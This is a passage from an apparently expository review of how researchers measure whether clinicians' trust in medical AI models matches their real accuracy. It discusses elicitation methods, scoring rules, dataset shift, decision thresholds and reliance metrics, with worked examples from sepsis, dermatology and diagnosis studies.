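In their skin-lesion study, Ventura and colleagues asked the same lay people about their general attitude, their trust in each prediction and its accuracy. Each participant judged 15 AI predictions about whether a lesion was melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The screen showed the lesion, a melanoma score, a map of the pixels that had most influenced the prediction, and a reliability score, which indicated how closely the image resembled those the model had learned from. Participants used sliders from 0 to 100 to rate their trust in each prediction, its trustworthiness and its accuracy.

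The three ratings were almost interchangeable. Trust and trustworthiness had a correlation of .93, trustworthiness and accuracy .91, and trust and accuracy .87. The averages were 70, 70 and 72. But participants rated the same predictions on the same kind of slider, which encourages similar answers, so these results don't establish that a question about trust can replace one about accuracy. Ventura and colleagues also suspect that people can't reliably separate the concepts without guidance. If so, the accuracy slider may have recorded a general good or bad impression rather than how often participants expected the predictions to be correct.

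Before the task, Ventura and colleagues randomly gave participants one of five introductions:

- no example predictions
- examples in which the AI was confident
- examples in which it was unconfident
- one example of each
- one example of each, plus a demonstration that rotating, blurring or brightening an image could greatly change the AI's output

People who saw the demonstration rated both trust and accuracy about 6 points higher than those who saw no examples. Confident and unconfident examples led to similar ratings.

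Which of the five sets of cases people saw affected their accuracy estimates more than the introduction did. The set explained about 7% of the variation in the estimates, and the introduction explained 5.0%. The set also explained a third of the variation in how far the estimates were from the AI's measured performance, compared with 3.1% for the introduction. On the general attitude scale, the set explained only 0.2% of the variation in scores and the introduction 2.4%. An attitude scale could therefore miss a difference in quality between two models that case-by-case questions would detect.

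Calibration did not detectably improve over the 15 cases, but the evidence is weak. The statistical models that would have tracked calibration over time could not be fitted reliably, so the finding rests on the level of trust, which declined slightly. That decline was no longer significant once the analysis included the introductions. There was also little reason to expect improvement, because participants never found out which predictions were right. Ventura and colleagues had told them the system's overall accuracy but not the true diagnoses.

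### How physicians rate language models

*Do I Trust the AI?* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured how capable physicians perceived language models to be, which is further from an accuracy estimate. Six language models and a group of physicians worked through nine clinical cases, questioning a simulated patient before proposing a diagnosis and treatment. Another 37 physicians then scored the results from 1 to 5 on seven qualities, such as the accuracy of the diagnosis and the logic of the questions, and ranked them from best to worst. Xu and colleagues used the rankings to weight each quality and combined the scores into a single measure of perceived capability. Whether an answer would be acceptable in real practice influenced the rankings more than any other quality, including diagnostic accuracy.

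Perceived capability rose with the models' accuracy on DiagnosisArena, a benchmark built from real clinical cases, but the gains shrank among the most accurate models. The two measures score diagnoses differently, so the smaller gains don't necessarily show that physicians undertrust the best models. The benchmark counts a diagnosis as correct only if it matches the reference, while the physicians' scale gave 3 out of 5 to a wrong diagnosis in the right direction and also covered treatment. Six models are also too few to establish the shape of this relationship.

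The physicians could see reference answers while they scored, so they were grading answers and didn't have to predict how often a model would be right, as clinicians on the ward do. The study helps show what physicians value in a model's answer, but its scores can't be subtracted from an accuracy figure.

### Confidence in oneself

He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Tool and tutor?*, also calculated a gap in percentage points, but theirs was between people's confidence in their own answers and the accuracy of those answers. In two experiments at a Chinese teaching hospital, 576 medical trainees learned to judge whether lung nodules on CT scans were malignant, some of them with help from an AI. They rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 10. A guess between two options is right half the time, so He and colleagues converted a rating of 1 to 50% and a rating of 10 to 100%, with equal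 steps in between, which made a rating of 7 equal to 83%. For each trainee, they took the absolute difference between average confidence and accuracy.

The first experiment, with 336 trainees, had these results:

| AI assistance | Accuracy | Average gap between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 13.6 points |
| During training only | 71.0% | 10.2 points |
| During the task only | 75.5% | 7.6 points |
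| During both | 81.3% | 6.2 points |

He and colleagues take the smaller gaps as a sign that trainees understood the task better. They may be right, but the gap would also shrink if overconfident trainees became more accurate and stayed just as confident. In the second experiment, trainees who had used the AI for 15 cases and then lost it had a gap of 6.6 points on the next 15, compared with 9.3 points for those who had never had it. They were also more accurate, which could again explain the smaller gap.

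The conversion to percentages is a further assumption, because a trainee who chooses 7 may not mean 83%. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026) avoids this assumption by using probabilities that 227 radiologists gave directly. A radiologist who puts the chance of a disease at 30% and decides the disease is absent is 70% confident in that decision.

Neither study measures trust in the AI. A doctor may be 95% sure of a diagnosis because the AI agreed, or because she ignored the AI and trusted her own reading. These two kinds of confidence can have opposite effects on reliance. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), people judged from photographs whether someone was over 21, with recommendations from an AI. Those who rated the AI's accuracy 10 points higher gave its recommendations about 3.4 percentage points more weight, while those who were 10 points more confident in their own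 judgement gave them 2.8 points less. A question such as "How confident are you when using the AI?" would not distinguish between the two.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Proximal Early Caries Lesion Detection* found that dental readers became more confident in their own assessments with AI support, whether or not those assessments were correct. Among students and general dentists, confidence also became less predictive of whether an assessment was correct. If a survey recorded only the rise in confidence, researchers could mistake it for growing trust in a good tool.

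### Incentives, rounding and the effect of asking

A doctor who dislikes a product may understate its accuracy, and one who helped choose it may overstate it. Paying for good estimates can counter this if the payment rule rewards honesty. Suppose a doctor privately believes that a flag has a 40% chance of being correct. If the study deducts money in proportion to the squared error, as in the Brier score, the expected penalty for answering b is

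0.4(1 − b)² + 0.6b²

This comes to 0.24 for the honest answer of 40%, 0.28 for an answer of 60% and 0.33 for an answer of 10%. No other answer does better than 40%. A penalty based on the plain distance between answer and outcome seems just as fair, but its expected value is

0.4(1 − b) + 0.6b = 0.4 + 0.2b

which is lowest when b is zero. The doctor would then do best to claim that the flag is certainly wrong.

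Ventura and colleagues paid a £1.50 bonus to the 10% of participants who estimated accuracy best. This encourages effort, but it can also reward gambling, because an estimate just outside the top 10% earns no more than a wild guess, and an unusual answer may be the best way to outdo the other participants. Sakamoto and colleagues paid their physicians nothing. It is hard to say how much either arrangement distorted the answers.

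Rounding adds error even when people answer honestly. An answer rounded to the nearest ten can be 5 points from the clinician's actual belief, which is as large as a 5-point tolerance. Rounding is most misleading near 100%. A clinician who knows that 95.3% of the running example's non-flags are right, but rounds to 100%, appears to believe that the model never misses an event. Asking how many of 100 unflagged patients will have the event makes it easier to answer "about five". An answer of 50% can mean either "half of them" or "I have no idea", and asking how sure the clinician is would help distinguish the two.

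Asking clinicians how accurate they think a model is may change what they think. In the study by Sakamoto and colleagues, the physicians who had judged every list put the AI's accuracy at 72.5%, while those who had only used the lists put it at 45%, close to the true 50%. (Sakamoto and colleagues call both figures means, but their breakdown of the answers allows a mean of at most 68% in the first group, so 72.5% is probably a median.) With ten physicians in each group, the difference could easily be chance (P = .12). If the difference is real, being asked repeatedly led physicians to overtrust an AI whose accuracy they would otherwise have estimated fairly well.

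*Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) found a related effect outside medicine. People who corrected the boxes that a system had drawn around objects in images thought it less accurate than people who only marked its answers right or wrong. The effect did not appear when the system sorted texts by topic and people adjusted its list of relevant words. A hospital that asks staff to correct a model's output should therefore be careful about comparing their estimates of its accuracy with those of staff who only read the output.

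### Whether clinicians have a number in mind

All these methods assume that the clinician already has a belief that can be expressed as a percentage, but interviews suggest that many beliefs are vaguer. In *Primary Care Doctors' Perspectives and Experiences With a Chest X-Ray AI Triage*, doctors gained confidence in an AI when it agreed with their own readings or with radiologists' reports. One remembered from a briefing that the sensitivity was "quite high" and was reassured that an X-ray the AI reported as normal was probably normal. This doctor had based a belief about negative predictive value on sensitivity, without a number for either.

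The belief may also depend on the case in front of the clinician. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* surveyed 65 radiologists about software that detects bleeding in the skull. Thirty-three agreed that they trusted the AI when its result matched their own interpretation, but only two did when it conflicted. If one of them estimated that the AI was 80% accurate, that figure would average over both situations. We could learn little from it about what the radiologist believes when the AI's result conflicts with their own, which is when the belief matters most.

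Estimates can also change over time. Although the system's accuracy was constant in the experiments by Honeycutt and colleagues, participants in the image experiment thought it was getting less accurate, and those in the text experiments thought it was getting more accurate.

A percentage can still be useful, because even a doctor with only a vague impression may give an estimate that is far too high, and the hospital would want to know. But before researchers interpret a small gap between the estimate and the model's actual accuracy, they should check how firm the estimate is. One way is to check whether a clinician's answers are consistent with each other. A clinician who thinks that 40% of flags and 95% of non-flags are right should put overall accuracy near 87%, since the model flags 15% of patients. If the same clinician says 70%, at least one of the three answers was probably improvised.

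Another check is to ask clinicians again a week later, before they have learned anything new about the model. Sakamoto and colleagues asked for the overall estimate only once, so their study can't show whether a physician who said 70% would have said 50% on another day. If a ward's answers typically move by 15 points between the two surveys, a nurse's estimate that is 10 points above the model's actual accuracy is not good evidence that she overtrusts it.

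## Held-out accuracy as the yardstick

A trust gap can mislead even when the clinician's estimate is firm, because the accuracy figure on the other side of the subtraction is also an estimate. Researchers usually take it from a validation study. Comparing it with a clinician's belief involves four assumptions:

- The held-out patients resemble the patients the clinician sees.
- The hospital recorded their outcomes correctly and completely.
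- The figure and the clinician's answer concern the same clinical question.
- Neither the model nor the care around it has changed since the test.

If any of these fails, a well-informed clinician can appear to overtrust or undertrust the model.

### One answer, three verdicts

Suppose a researcher asks a doctor how often the model in the running example is right, and the doctor says 60%.

| Reference figure | Value | Trust gap | Verdict |
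|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 87% | −27 points | Undertrust |
| PPV | 40% | +20 points | Overtrust |
| Sensitivity | 60% | 0 | Calibrated |

A researcher who picks the reference after seeing the answers can reach any of these verdicts, so the researcher has to pick it first and ask a question that matches it. PPV suits a nurse deciding what to do about an alert, and the matching question is "Of 100 patients the model flags, how many have the event?" For a manager deciding whether the ward can stop its own screening rounds, sensitivity is the better reference, and the question becomes "Of 100 patients who have the event, how many does the model flag?"

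High agreement with clinicians doesn't guarantee high sensitivity. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which an AI checks 100 medical notes for a missing safety instruction. It misses five unsafe notes and raises five false alarms, so it agrees with clinicians on 90% of the notes. Its sensitivity, the share of unsafe notes it catches, is also 90% if 50 of the notes are unsafe, but zero if only five are.

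Accuracy can even fall when a model improves. With a threshold of 10%, the ovarian tumour model ADNEX put 578 of 894 women in the high-risk group. Of these, 414 had a malignant tumour, and the model missed another 20 women who did. Its accuracy was 79% and its PPV 72%. When Van Calster and colleagues corrected its probabilities, which had been too low, calibration and sensitivity improved but accuracy and PPV fell. Accuracy counts a missed cancer and an unnecessary operation as equally bad, whereas a 10% threshold implies that the missed cancer is nine times worse. A doctor who had correctly estimated the old model's accuracy at 79%, and kept that estimate, would appear to overtrust the corrected model even though it is better.

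### A probability without a flag

Some models display a risk without ever turning it into a flag. Their individual predictions are not simply right or wrong, so "accuracy" can mean several things.

Accuracy can mean how well a model ranks patients by risk, which the AUC measures. An AUC of 0.87 does not mean the model is right 87% of the time. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing all of ADNEX's probabilities by 100 would leave its AUC at 0.91, but no woman would then reach the threshold for the more extensive operation.

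It can also mean model calibration. A model that gave every patient in the running example a 10% risk would match the overall event rate but wouldn't separate higher-risk patients from lower-risk ones. The Brier score of the model's predicted risks reflects both ranking and calibration. Predicting 10% for everyone would score 0.09. A scaled version sets that result to 0 and perfect prediction to 1.

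None of these is a share of correct predictions, so a researcher can't subtract any of them from a clinician's percentage. The researcher can avoid this problem by asking how many of 100 patients with the same displayed risk will have the event. If the model displays 12% and 20 of the 100 have the event, a clinician who answers 20 has an accurate belief about those patients, and the model is miscalibrated.

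### Which predictions count

A sepsis model scores the same patient many times, and its measured accuracy depends on which scores the researcher includes. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) tested the first version of Epic's model on 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, using the hospital's own alert threshold throughout.

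| Predictions included | PPV | Sensitivity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, until discharge | 16% | 79% | 0.87 |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 8% | 38% | 0.62 |
| Only those before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 5% | 20% | 0.47 |

Signs of treatment included orders for antibiotics, fluids or certain blood tests. In 85% of the stays with sepsis, these signs came before the patient met the formal criteria, so staff had often already begun to act. Sepsis occurred in 4.9% of all stays, so an alert in the bottom row was about as informative as picking a patient at random.

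A nurse who says that one in six flagged patients has sepsis and a colleague who says one in twenty are both correct, the nurse for the top row and the colleague for the bottom. The bottom row is the better reference if the hospital wants to know whether alerts help staff who don't yet suspect sepsis. These orders are only a proxy for suspicion, since doctors also give fluids and antibiotics for other reasons.

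Researchers also have to decide whether to count patients or predictions, a choice that Tuttle and colleagues examine for the updated Epic model. In the running example, suppose each correctly flagged patient sets off one alert and each falsely flagged patient sets off three. The PPV per patient is still 40%, but only 60 of the 330 alerts (18%) are right. A nurse who has to answer every alert could reasonably give 18% as the PPV.

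### Who decides what happened

Abou Mrad and colleagues define ground truth as the best available way to establish the condition a model assesses. For some models it is a recorded event. One American surgical risk calculator, for example, drew on data from 1.4 million patients that already recorded any deaths and complications. For other models, experts have to supply the ground truth, as when researchers tested a model that reads retinal photographs against the majority decision of at least seven eye specialists.

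In an audit of 124 urology consultations, three urologists reached only slight to fair agreement on which of an AI's warnings were meaningful, so the AI's measured accuracy depended on whose judgement the researchers used. Another urologist who disputed the resulting figure might have been applying a different standard for what counts as meaningful, rather than misjudging the AI.

The number of sepsis cases depends partly on the definition. Kamran and colleagues counted patients who met either of two official American definitions, so a hospital that used only one would count fewer. A few errors in the records can also change PPV much more than overall accuracy. Suppose a chart review in the running example finds that 20 of the 90 false alarms were real events that nobody had recorded. Overall accuracy rises by only 2 points, to 89%, but PPV rises from 40% to 53%. Before the review, a doctor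 who estimated PPV at 53% would have appeared to overtrust the flags by 13 points. Treatment can also change the outcome, and van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) find that a model can perform well after deployment and still harm patients.

### Patients unlike those in the test

Dataset shift is a mismatch between the data used to build a model and the data it receives in practice. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) distinguishes three kinds. In covariate shift, the mix of patients changes, as when a hospital applies a model trained on older people to young adults. In label shift, the predicted event becomes more or less common, as in an outbreak. In concept shift, the risk associated with the same findings changes.

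Label shift alone can make an accurate belief look wrong. The model in the running example has a sensitivity of 60% and correctly leaves 90% of patients without the event unflagged. If both figures stay the same while the event rate varies, the results are:

| Event rate on the ward | Accuracy | PPV | NPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 88.5% | 24% | 97.7% |
| 10% (published test) | 87% | 40% | 95.3% |
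| 20% | 84% | 60% | 90% |

A nurse on the ward with a 20% event rate who says that 60% of flags are right has described her ward exactly. Against the published PPV, she appears to overtrust the model by 20 points. Writing b for her belief, the gap has two parts:

b − a_published = (b − a_local) + (a_local − a_published)

The part in the first brackets is the nurse's own error, which is zero here. The rest is false miscalibration, a difference between hospitals that the study wrongly attributes to her.

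Accuracy often differs greatly between hospitals. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* cites a review of 86 radiology algorithms, of which 81% were less accurate on outside data and nearly a quarter lost at least 0.1 in AUC. According to *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*, the best algorithm in a 2019 skin-lesion competition had a balanced accuracy (its average accuracy across diagnoses) of 82.0% on familiar data but 58.8% on a more clinically varied set.

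Epic reported an AUC of between 0.76 and 0.83 for its first sepsis model. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined external tests covering 922,754 patients and found an AUC of 0.65. Almost all the variation between the results reflected real differences rather than chance, so the combined figure may describe few individual hospitals. Wong and colleagues found a higher AUC of 0.82 to 0.92 for the updated model, but they still advise hospitals to test it locally.

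Models tend to perform worse in outside tests than in their developers' own, so a clinician who rates a model below its published accuracy deserves more benefit of the doubt than one who rates it above. But clinicians who dislike a model can also easily claim that their patients are different, and only a local test can settle the matter. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, suggest first running a model in a new setting without showing clinicians its output.

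Accuracy can also differ between groups within one hospital. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) analyses a model that has learned to predict from clinicians' actions, which are a more reliable guide for some patients than for others. In an invented example, such a model is right for 95% of one group and 55% of another group of the same size, so its published accuracy is 75%. Its stated probability of being right is also always 75%. A doctor who treats only the second group and estimates the model's accuracy at 55% would appear to undertrust it by 20 points when compared with the published figure. The model's stated probability is off by 20 points in both groups, so the size of the calibration error alone would not show which group gets worse predictions.

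In *Extrinsic Trust as a Contractual Framework for Accountable AI in Health Care*, Kelly (2026) proposes that trust in a clinical model should rest on explicit promises that a hospital can check. Developers would state which patients the model is for and report its accuracy and calibration by age, sex, ethnicity and clinical subtype. The model would have to signal greater uncertainty about unfamiliar patients. The hospital would agree in advance what counts as a breach, such as a statistically significant rise in calibration error. The paper is a viewpoint that illustrates the proposal with a vignette and does not test it. The proposal would still give researchers a better yardstick than a single overall accuracy figure, although Kelly acknowledges that some subgroups will be too small to analyse.

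### When the figure is out of date

In April 2020, the University of Michigan switched off its sepsis model because the Covid-19 pandemic had led to spurious alerts. Finlayson and colleagues explain that the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. A nurse who had stopped believing the alerts that month would have appeared to trust the model too little if judged against any accuracy figure from 2019.

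Less dramatic changes can have the same effect. A software update may redefine a variable the model uses, a more sensitive blood test may change what a detectable result means, or a new treatment may lower the risk of patients who would once have had the event. Finlayson and colleagues therefore ask clinicians to take note when a model's predictions differ from their own judgement. A study that automatically scores this disagreement as miscalibration could discard an early warning of these changes.

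*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) notes that hospitals often check deployed models only sporadically and by average performance. Until a hospital re-estimates the model's accuracy, a researcher can at least report the date, software version and alert threshold for the reference figure.

### The error in a small test

Some studies score clinicians against the model's accuracy on the few cases they saw. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time and a researcher draws 15 of its predictions at random. The standard error of the accuracy in that sample is

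√(0.8 × 0.2 / 15) = 0.103

or about 10 points. A clinician who knows the true figure and says 80% will still show an average absolute gap of about 8 points. Only a quarter of such samples contain exactly 12 correct predictions, and a sample with 11 or 13 is already 6.7 points off. With a tolerance of 5 points, the researcher would call this perfectly informed clinician miscalibrated three times out of four.

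Recruiting more clinicians doesn't help if they all see the same 15 cases. If 10 of the predictions happen to be right, everyone who says 80% appears to overtrust the model by 13 points, and averaging their answers doesn't shrink that gap. Increasing the number of cases to 400 reduces the standard error to 2 points and the average absolute gap to about 1.6.

The problem disappears if the researcher asks how many of those 15 predictions were right, because that count is exact. To assess the model in general, the researcher needs a large held-out test as the reference. Even in a large test, the problem returns for small subgroups. If the test includes 100 patients from a particular group and the model flags 15 of them, the standard error of a 40% PPV is nearly 13 points.

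### Published accuracy and experience

Clinicians may know a model's published accuracy and also have a little experience with it themselves. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) is the founding study of how people respond to both. Lay participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, predicted whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to see their date again, then saw a model's prediction and could change their answer. After 20 tasks, they learned how accurate they and the model had been, and then did 20 more.

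| Participants | Stated accuracy on held-out data | Model's accuracy on the first 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1,994 | None given, 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% | 80% |
| 757 | 60% or 90% | 55% or 100% |
| 1,042 | 50% or 90% | 55%, 80% or 100% |

In the first experiment, the stated accuracies were true. Four models had achieved them on 500 held-out cases, but made identical predictions on the 40 cases that Yin and colleagues selected. The held-out accuracies therefore did not help participants distinguish between the models on those 40 cases.

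Before the feedback, people followed the model more often when its stated accuracy was 90% or 95% than when it was lower or not given. Stated accuracy explained 3.6% of the variation in how often their final answers agreed with the model's, and 4.9% of the variation in trust on a 1-to-10 scale. After the feedback, these shares fell to 0.7% and 0.8%. A bonus for correct answers made no detectable difference.

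In the second experiment, stated accuracy still had an effect after people saw the model get everything right, but had no detectable effect after they saw it get only 55% right. The third experiment used a wider range of stated accuracies. In it, both stated and observed accuracy affected how often people changed their answers to match the model's and how much they said they trusted it.

Sampling error helps show how reasonable these responses were. A model that is right 90% of the time will get 16 or fewer of 20 random cases right about 13% of the time, so an observed accuracy of 80% is weak evidence against the stated 90%. An observed accuracy of 55% is strong evidence, because the same model would get 11 or fewer right in less than one in 10,000 such samples. Yin and colleagues warn that people may come to distrust an accurate model because its first few predictions were wrong.

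In the first experiment, people followed the model more after the feedback, even if they had read that it was 95% accurate and then saw it score 80%. Yin and colleagues suggest that people compared the model with themselves, since only 3.4% of them had matched its accuracy. Someone could lower their estimate of the model's accuracy from 95% to 80% and still follow it more after discovering how poor their own guesses were. The study didn't collect percentage estimates of the model's accuracy, so its data can't be used to calculate a trust gap.

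*When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2022) asked 1,224 lay participants to state the probability that each prediction was correct. Among those who saw the less accurate set of predictions, raising the stated accuracy from 60% to 90% raised the average estimate by only 2.7 points before any feedback, or 0.09 points for each point of stated accuracy. Showing high rather than low model confidence beside each prediction raised estimates by 7.2 points, perhaps because people anchored on a number on the same scale as their answer. After feedback, the model's observed accuracy affected estimates more than its stated accuracy did.

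Other studies raise doubts about what people learn from an accuracy figure. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), participants trying to detect deception trusted a model more when they saw any accuracy figure, even 50%. *The Value of AI Guidance in Human Examination of Synthetically-Generated Faces* (2022) gave some participants false figures. Participants agreed more with a 90% accurate model than with a 60% accurate one, even when they read that the better model was only 60% accurate. They may not have noticed that it was better, though, because anyone with some skill at a task will agree more often with an accurate model than with a poor one.

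Yin and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to doctors making life-or-death decisions. Doctors have their own expertise to weigh against a model's predictions, and they may misjudge how good that expertise is. *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023) describes a study that used familiar analogies to explain a loan-prediction system's 75% accuracy to lay people. The analogies did not lead people to rely on the system more appropriately, and He, Buijsman and Gadiraju suspect that people overestimated their own ability. If so, a person could know exactly how accurate a model is and still overrule it too often.

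## Whether calibrated trust predicts good use of the model

A clinician who knows a model's exact accuracy still has to decide what to do for each patient. That decision also depends on how much treatment helps people who need it and how much it harms people who don't.

### When to act on a flag

Let p be the chance that a patient has the event, B the benefit of treating someone who does, and H the harm of treating someone who doesn't. Treatment is worthwhile on average if

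p × B > (1 − p) × H

*Decision curve analysis revisited* rearranges this into a threshold. The clinician should treat when

p > H / (H + B)

*Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* gives an example in which missing a cancer is four times as bad as performing an unnecessary invasive procedure, so the threshold is 1 / (1 + 4), or 20%.

In the running example, 40% of flags are correct. A clinician with a 20% threshold should act on all 150 flags, even while correctly believing that each one is probably a false alarm. If the harm of one unnecessary treatment counts as 1 unit, treating the 60 patients who have the event gains 240 units and treating the other 90 causes 90 units of harm, for a net gain of 150 units compared with ignoring the flags.

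The same arithmetic shows which mistaken beliefs matter. The table assumes a 20% threshold and a clinician who follows the rule and knows nothing else about the patients.

| True PPV | Believed PPV | Trust gap | Decision | Loss per 100 flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 80% | +40 points | Treat | 0 |
| 40% | 25% | −15 points | Treat | 0 |
| 40% | 15% | −25 points | Don't treat | 100 units |
| 22% | 18% | −4 points | Don't treat | 10 units |

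If 40% of flags are right, a clinician who thinks 80% are right overtrusts them by 40 points but treats the same patients as one who knows the true figure, because both figures are on the same side of the treatment threshold. A gap of only 4 points, within a 5-point tolerance, leads to the wrong decision if the threshold lies between the clinician's belief and the PPV. The loss is small in that case, because treating and not treating are almost equally good when the PPV is so close to the threshold. To find out whether a trust gap affects care, researchers should therefore check whether the clinician's belief and the measured PPV fall on the same side of the threshold.

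Whether mistaken beliefs about unflagged patients matter also depends on the threshold. The clinician who thought 88.2% of non-flags were right put an unflagged patient's risk at nearly 12%, when it was 4.7%. This error doesn't affect whom the clinician treats at a 20% threshold, but at a 10% threshold, like the one for the ovarian tumour model ADNEX, the clinician would treat all 850 unflagged patients, of whom 40 have the event.

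*Decision curve analysis revisited* describes the balance of harm and benefit as typically subjective, varying between clinicians and between patients. Two doctors who agree that 40% of flags are right can reasonably act differently if one has a threshold of 20% and the other has a threshold of 50%. Doctors may also have more than two options. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, derived separate thresholds for ordering a test and for treating without one. A doctor who responds to a flag with a blood test instead of antibiotics may be using the model well, but a study that counted only prescriptions would record the flag as ignored.

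Clinicians can also do better than the rule if they have information the model doesn't use. Suppose 72 of the 90 falsely flagged patients have a harmless explanation for their abnormal readings, such as a recent operation, and so do 12 of the 60 flagged patients who have the event. Only 14% of these 84 patients have the event, below the 20% threshold. A doctor who treats only the other 66 flagged patients gains 174 units instead of 150, despite missing 12 events. This doctor acts on 44% of the flags and a colleague without that information acts on all of them, although both correctly believe the PPV is 40%.

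### Switching to good advice and resisting bad advice

To measure reliance, many experiments ask people to answer alone, show them the AI's advice, and let them answer again. Schemmer and colleagues (2023) defined two rates for this design, which *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces:

- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers cases in which the first answer was wrong and the advice was right. It is the share in which the person switched to the right answer.
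- Relative self-reliance (RSR) covers cases in which the first answer was right and the advice was wrong. It is the share in which the person kept the right answer.

Both rates leave out cases in which the person and the AI agreed from the start. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) explains that these cases don't clearly show reliance, because the person might have given the same answer without any advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) makes a similar criticism of studies that only count how often people agree with an AI.

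Someone who always switches to the AI's advice has a RAIR of 100% and an RSR of 0%, and someone who never switches has the reverse. To score high on both, a person has to tell good advice from bad.

But the two rates measure only whether each answer matched the outcome, not how harmful different errors are. Suppose a doctor initially expects none of the 150 flagged patients to have the event, then treats all of them because the treatment threshold is 20%. If a researcher counts treatment as a prediction of the event, the doctor has a RAIR of 100% (60 out of 60) and an RSR of 0% (0 out of 90). That RSR looks like blind obedience, although treating everyone was the best policy without further information. A low RSR is better evidence of poor reliance when the two kinds of error are about equally bad, or when people are only classifying cases rather than choosing treatments.

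### Dermatologists who rarely changed their minds

In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) calculated both rates for 223 dermatologists with an average of 15 years' experience. Each dermatologist judged 24 images of skin lesions on a slider from "definitely benign" to "definitely malignant", then saw an AI's rating and could move the slider. The researchers told them the AI was 80% accurate, and it was right on 19 of the 24 images. The dermatologists didn't learn which ratings were wrong until the end.

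| First answer | AI advice | Number of judgements | Final answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 1,384 | 139 (10.0%) |
| Right | Wrong | 569 | 487 (85.6%) |
| Right | Right | 2,853 | 2,847 (99.8%) |
| Wrong | Wrong | 546 | 3 (0.5%) |

The dermatologists corrected 10.0% of their errors when the AI gave the right answer (the RAIR) and kept 85.6% of their correct answers when the AI gave a wrong one (the RSR). They rarely changed their answers whether the advice was right or wrong, so the high RSR is weak evidence that they were good at spotting bad advice. They were more likely to abandon a correct answer after wrong advice (14.4%) than to correct an error after right advice (10.0%). Their accuracy rose from 64% to 65%, whereas copying the AI every time would have given them 79%.

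The scoring may exaggerate some of these figures. An answer between 41 and 60 on the slider counted as wrong whichever way it leaned, so some recorded errors were expressions of doubt, and a small movement of the slider could turn a right answer into a wrong one. The dermatologists moved the slider slightly further towards correct advice than towards incorrect advice.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) offers a way to diagnose such a result by comparing people's performance with that of a rational decision-maker facing the same task. It splits the shortfall into the part due to following the AI too often or too rarely and the part due to failing to tell cases apart. The dermatologists probably lost mainly by following the AI too rarely, since they would have done much better by following it every time, which requires no ability to spot its mistakes.

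The participants all knew the AI's accuracy, so their reluctance can't be explained by not knowing the figure. They may not have believed the figure, or they may have thought they were more accurate than the AI. Küper and colleagues measured trust by having participants rate five statements, such as "I believe in the system", on a five-point scale. They didn't ask participants to estimate the AI's accuracy or their own.

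Dermatologists who trusted the AI more had a higher RAIR and a lower RSR, meaning they switched more often both to right answers and to wrong ones. The relationship was weak. Küper and colleagues report that trust explained 24.1% of the variation in RAIR and 21% in RSR, but their test statistics imply about 6% and 4%. The published figures look like unsquared correlations of 0.24 and 0.21.

Even people's own reports of how much they rely on an AI only moderately predict how often they follow its recommendations. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), these reports explained 18% of the variation.

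### Physicians who judged the AI correctly

A study of 20 physicians by Sakamoto and colleagues was an early attempt to link physicians' judgement of an AI to their own accuracy. The ten who judged whether each AI-generated list included the correct diagnosis were right in 123 of 200 cases (61.5%). They diagnosed 54.5% of patients correctly when they were right about the list and 20.8% when they were wrong.

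Physicians judged the AI's list correctly much more often when it included the right diagnosis. The list included it in 87 of the 123 cases that they judged correctly and in 13 of the 77 that they misjudged. A physician who has the right diagnosis on the screen is more likely to give it, whatever they think of the list, so the more than twofold difference in accuracy between these two groups of cases does not show how much judging the AI well helps.

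This alone could produce the whole difference. Suppose the physicians diagnosed 73% of patients correctly when the list included the right diagnosis and 10% when it didn't, and that their opinion of the list made no difference. Their accuracy would then be

(87 × 73% + 36 × 10%) / 123 = 54.6%

when they judged the list correctly, and

(13 × 73% + 64 × 10%) / 77 = 20.6%

when they misjudged it. These are almost exactly the figures that Sakamoto and colleagues observed. Their statistical model adjusted for how common the disease was, how typical the symptoms were, and the physician's sex and experience, but not for whether the list was right.

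A physician's diagnostic skill can also improve the calibration of their trust. A physician who recognises appendicitis from the patient's history can check whether it is on the AI's list, and will then be right about both the patient and the AI.

Sakamoto and colleagues randomly assigned physicians to the two groups, so comparing the groups is more informative. The physicians who judged the lists diagnosed 41.5% of cases correctly, against 46% for those who only used them (P = .27). The confidence interval allows a benefit from judging the lists of at most about 4 percentage points. However, answering a question about each list didn't calibrate the physicians' trust, since they still accepted most of the bad lists. The result is therefore evidence against using the question as a remedy, but it hardly tests whether better-calibrated physicians would make better diagnoses.

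### Lower trust in wrong advice

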